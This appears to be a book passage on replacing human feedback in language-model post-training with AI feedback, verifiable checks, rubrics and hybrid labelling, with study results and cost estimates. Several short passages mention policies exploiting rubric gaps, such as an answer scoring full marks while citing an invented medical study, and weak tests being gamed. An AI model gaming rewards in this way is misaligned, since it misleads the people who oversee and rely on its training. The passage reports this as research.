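The most direct substitute is AI feedback, in which a language model makes the comparisons. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, estimates that a comparison from a human costs between $1 and $10 or more, while one from a model costs less than a cent. He adds that the method worked well only once models reached about GPT-4's level.

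Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, was the first documented large-scale use of AI feedback in this kind of training. It starts with a constitution, a list of principles that people have written, and has two stages:

1. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer in light of one principle (such as whether it encourages violence), and rewrites it. After several rounds with different principles, the final version becomes an example for supervised fine-tuning.
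2. A language model reads two answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. A reward model learns from these choices, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual.

People therefore decide what counts as a good answer before training, but don't apply the standard to each case. In Anthropic's original experiment, people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, and the model judged only harmlessness. Written principles have some advantages over labels. Anyone can read them and object, and a developer who changes a principle can have every comparison judged again within days. But if a reasonable principle leads to a cold or absurd reply, no evaluator is there to notice.

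In 2023 Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI feedback with human feedback. Human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI feedback to those from a supervised model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human feedback. In direct comparisons between the two policies, raters preferred each half the time. On helpfulness, raters preferred the policy trained on AI feedback to the one trained on human feedback 52% of the time. In a separate test, they judged 88% of replies from the policy trained on AI feedback harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback and 64% for the supervised model.

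A later version of the paper also reports an experiment in which the language model scored each output during reinforcement learning, so there was no reward model to become outdated. Raters preferred its summaries 60% of the time over those from the usual method with a judge of the same size. This is further evidence that judging outputs as they are produced helps, even when a model does the judging instead of people.

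These results are strong evidence that training on AI feedback can please people about as well as training on human feedback on fairly simple tasks. But the tests relied on raters' judgement, so they wouldn't reveal a false claim that both the raters and the model had missed.

Lambert passes on a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. If nine people each pick the better answer 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority will be right about 90% of the time. But if a model always prefers the wrong answer to a certain kind of question, asking it nine times doesn't help. The rule understates human bias, though, because evaluators also share habits such as trusting confident answers. Models also tend to prefer their own text.

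### What the same money buys

Lee and colleagues gave both methods similar amounts of data. A developer with a fixed budget can buy far more AI labels than human ones, so Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared the two at equal cost. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters either on existing human comparisons, priced at $1.30 each, or on conversations that one model wrote and another judged, priced at one to two cents each. A separate model then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers.

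The first few hundred dollars spent on synthetic data brought most of its benefit to helpfulness, and further spending added little. The same money bought at most a few hundred human comparisons, which hardly improved the models. With 10,000 human comparisons, which cost $13,000, two of the three models became more helpful than their best versions trained on synthetic data.

On summaries, human data never worked as well as synthetic data. The Llama model's best win rate was 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. The Qwen model's win rate fell from 41% to 20% after 230 human examples, and it took about 6,000 to recover.

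The study doesn't isolate the value of human judgement, because the two kinds of data also contained different answers. The human comparisons of summaries came from Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 project, so the models learned to imitate summaries by people and much older models. The synthetic data came from a recent model. A language model also did the final judging. Banerjee and colleagues checked it against two members of their team on 50 comparisons per task. It agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other, but the two people disagreed on 40% of the summaries. The price of $1.30 per comparison favours human data, however, because at the typical trainer's $2.58, the 10,000 comparisons would cost nearly $26,000.

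Both datasets were also fixed before training. The price difference matters even more for continual feedback. Guo and colleagues needed about 256,000 samples before fresh AI judgements visibly changed a policy. At a cent each, the AI judgements would cost about $2,600, while typical trainers would cost about $660,000. With that method, developers can afford fully online feedback by replacing people with AI, but the up-to-date judgements give the policy no new information about what people want.

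According to Lambert, AI feedback has become the default, yet the leading companies still treat their human comparison data as an advantage over competitors. No study has established the best balance between human and AI feedback across different kinds of task.

### Checks that need no judge

Verifiable rewards, such as those for passing a test or giving a correct answer, need no judge. According to 凤凰网, they worked first in software, because a computer can check whether a program compiles and prints the right output. Chatbots trained on people's ratings, by contrast, had become good at sounding clever but were not reliable enough for real work.

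People still choose the problems and write the answer key or tests. They do this before training, and their work applies to every later version of the policy because a correct answer stays correct whichever version produced it. Distribution shift therefore does much less harm to these checks than to a reward model. For judging accuracy, a good check is better than a human evaluator, who may be tired or impressed by confident wording.

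The check covers only what somebody thought to test. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A program can easily check the letters, but can't tell whether the poem is any good. Weak tests can do damage, as they did in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. On most questions about values, such as how frankly to answer someone who is grieving, a program has nothing to check.

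### Rubrics

Rubrics extend checks to work that has no single right answer. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, and a language model decides which criteria an answer meets. 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have spent billions of dollars having professionals define what good work looks like in their fields. On Katya's first project, hundreds of people invented requests, wrote ideal answers, and listed everything that made those answers ideal. Each task took several hours.

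In one method that Lambert describes, essential, important and optional criteria carry weights from 1 to 5, and common mistakes carry −1 or −2. Take a question from someone with chest pain, and this made-up rubric:

- The answer says to call an ambulance (5).
- It explains why the symptoms are urgent (3).
- It's easy to follow (1).
- It recommends a drug without asking about allergies (−2).

The maximum score is 9. An answer that meets the first two criteria but makes the mistake about drugs gets 6, or 67%. An answer that clearly explains the danger but never mentions an ambulance gets 4, or 44%. The reward is more informative than a comparison because it depends on stated reasons.

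Rubrics also spread the cost of an expert's time over many answers. Suppose an expert paid $111 an hour spends three hours writing a prompt and its rubric, for a total of $333. If the policy answers the prompt 500 times during training, the expert's work costs about 67 cents per answer. Every answer can come from the current version of the policy, even though the expert finished the rubric long before that version existed.

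But the expert also can't react to what the policy learns after the rubric is written. An answer that meets all three positive criteria but cites an invented medical study would score 100%, because no criterion covers studies. Policies can learn to exploit gaps like this. In 2025 Rezaei and colleagues updated rubrics during training. A language model compared the current policy's answers with those of a reference policy and added criteria for important differences. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. Criteria can evidently become outdated, much as reward models can.

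People also contribute less to rubrics now that language models write many of them. The model follows general instructions for the subject and writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. Lambert reports that rubrics have improved scientific reasoning and factual accuracy. A rubric for values is only as good as its criteria, and the people who write them may not resemble the people the answers affect.

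### Sending only the hard cases to people

Models can also label most comparisons, leaving people to label the rest. In RLTHF, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025, a language model first labels every comparison. A reward model trained on those labels then helps to find the ones the language model probably got wrong. People correct some of these, the reward model trains again, and the process repeats. On two public datasets of helpfulness and summary comparisons, RLTHF matched the results of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work.

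In the weekly programme, experts would judge 350 of the 5,000 comparisons, or 7%. At the average expert's $9.25 per comparison, this would cost about $3,200, plus about $50 for the AI labels, instead of $46,250 for experts to judge all 5,000. But difficult cases take longer. At 15 minutes each, the 350 expert judgements would cost about $9,700, still far less than $46,250.

Simply adding human data to AI data doesn't have the same effect. When Banerjee and colleagues divided $13,000 between the two without considering which comparisons needed a person, nearly every mixture did worse than the better source alone. Miranda and colleagues, who trained a model in 2025 to decide which comparisons should go to people, found that human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns, so choosing well isn't just a matter of difficulty.

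These schemes preserve more of continual human feedback than the other substitutes do, because people give judgements during training and can assess the latest policy's answers. Their weakness is that the system has to detect when the model might be wrong, and the model's consistency across repeated answers is a poor guide to that. Banerjee and colleagues found that the model that labelled their helpfulness data gave the same verdict about 92% of the time when asked 32 times, but they warn that such consistency doesn't mean the verdicts reflect human preferences.

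Suppose the model mislabels 500 of the week's 5,000 comparisons. Its confidence is low on 300 of these, which go to people, and high on the other 200. Even if people correct all 300, 4% of the week's labels remain wrong. If most of these errors involve the same kind of answer, the policy can learn to produce more of it, and the model will keep labeling it as better.

As a precaution, people can check a random sample of the comparisons that the model seems sure about. Checking 100 of the remaining 4,650 would cost about $925 a week at the average expert's rate, and the sample would contain about four of the mistakes. Those four would be enough to reveal that something was wrong, provided the expert had the time and knowledge to spot them.
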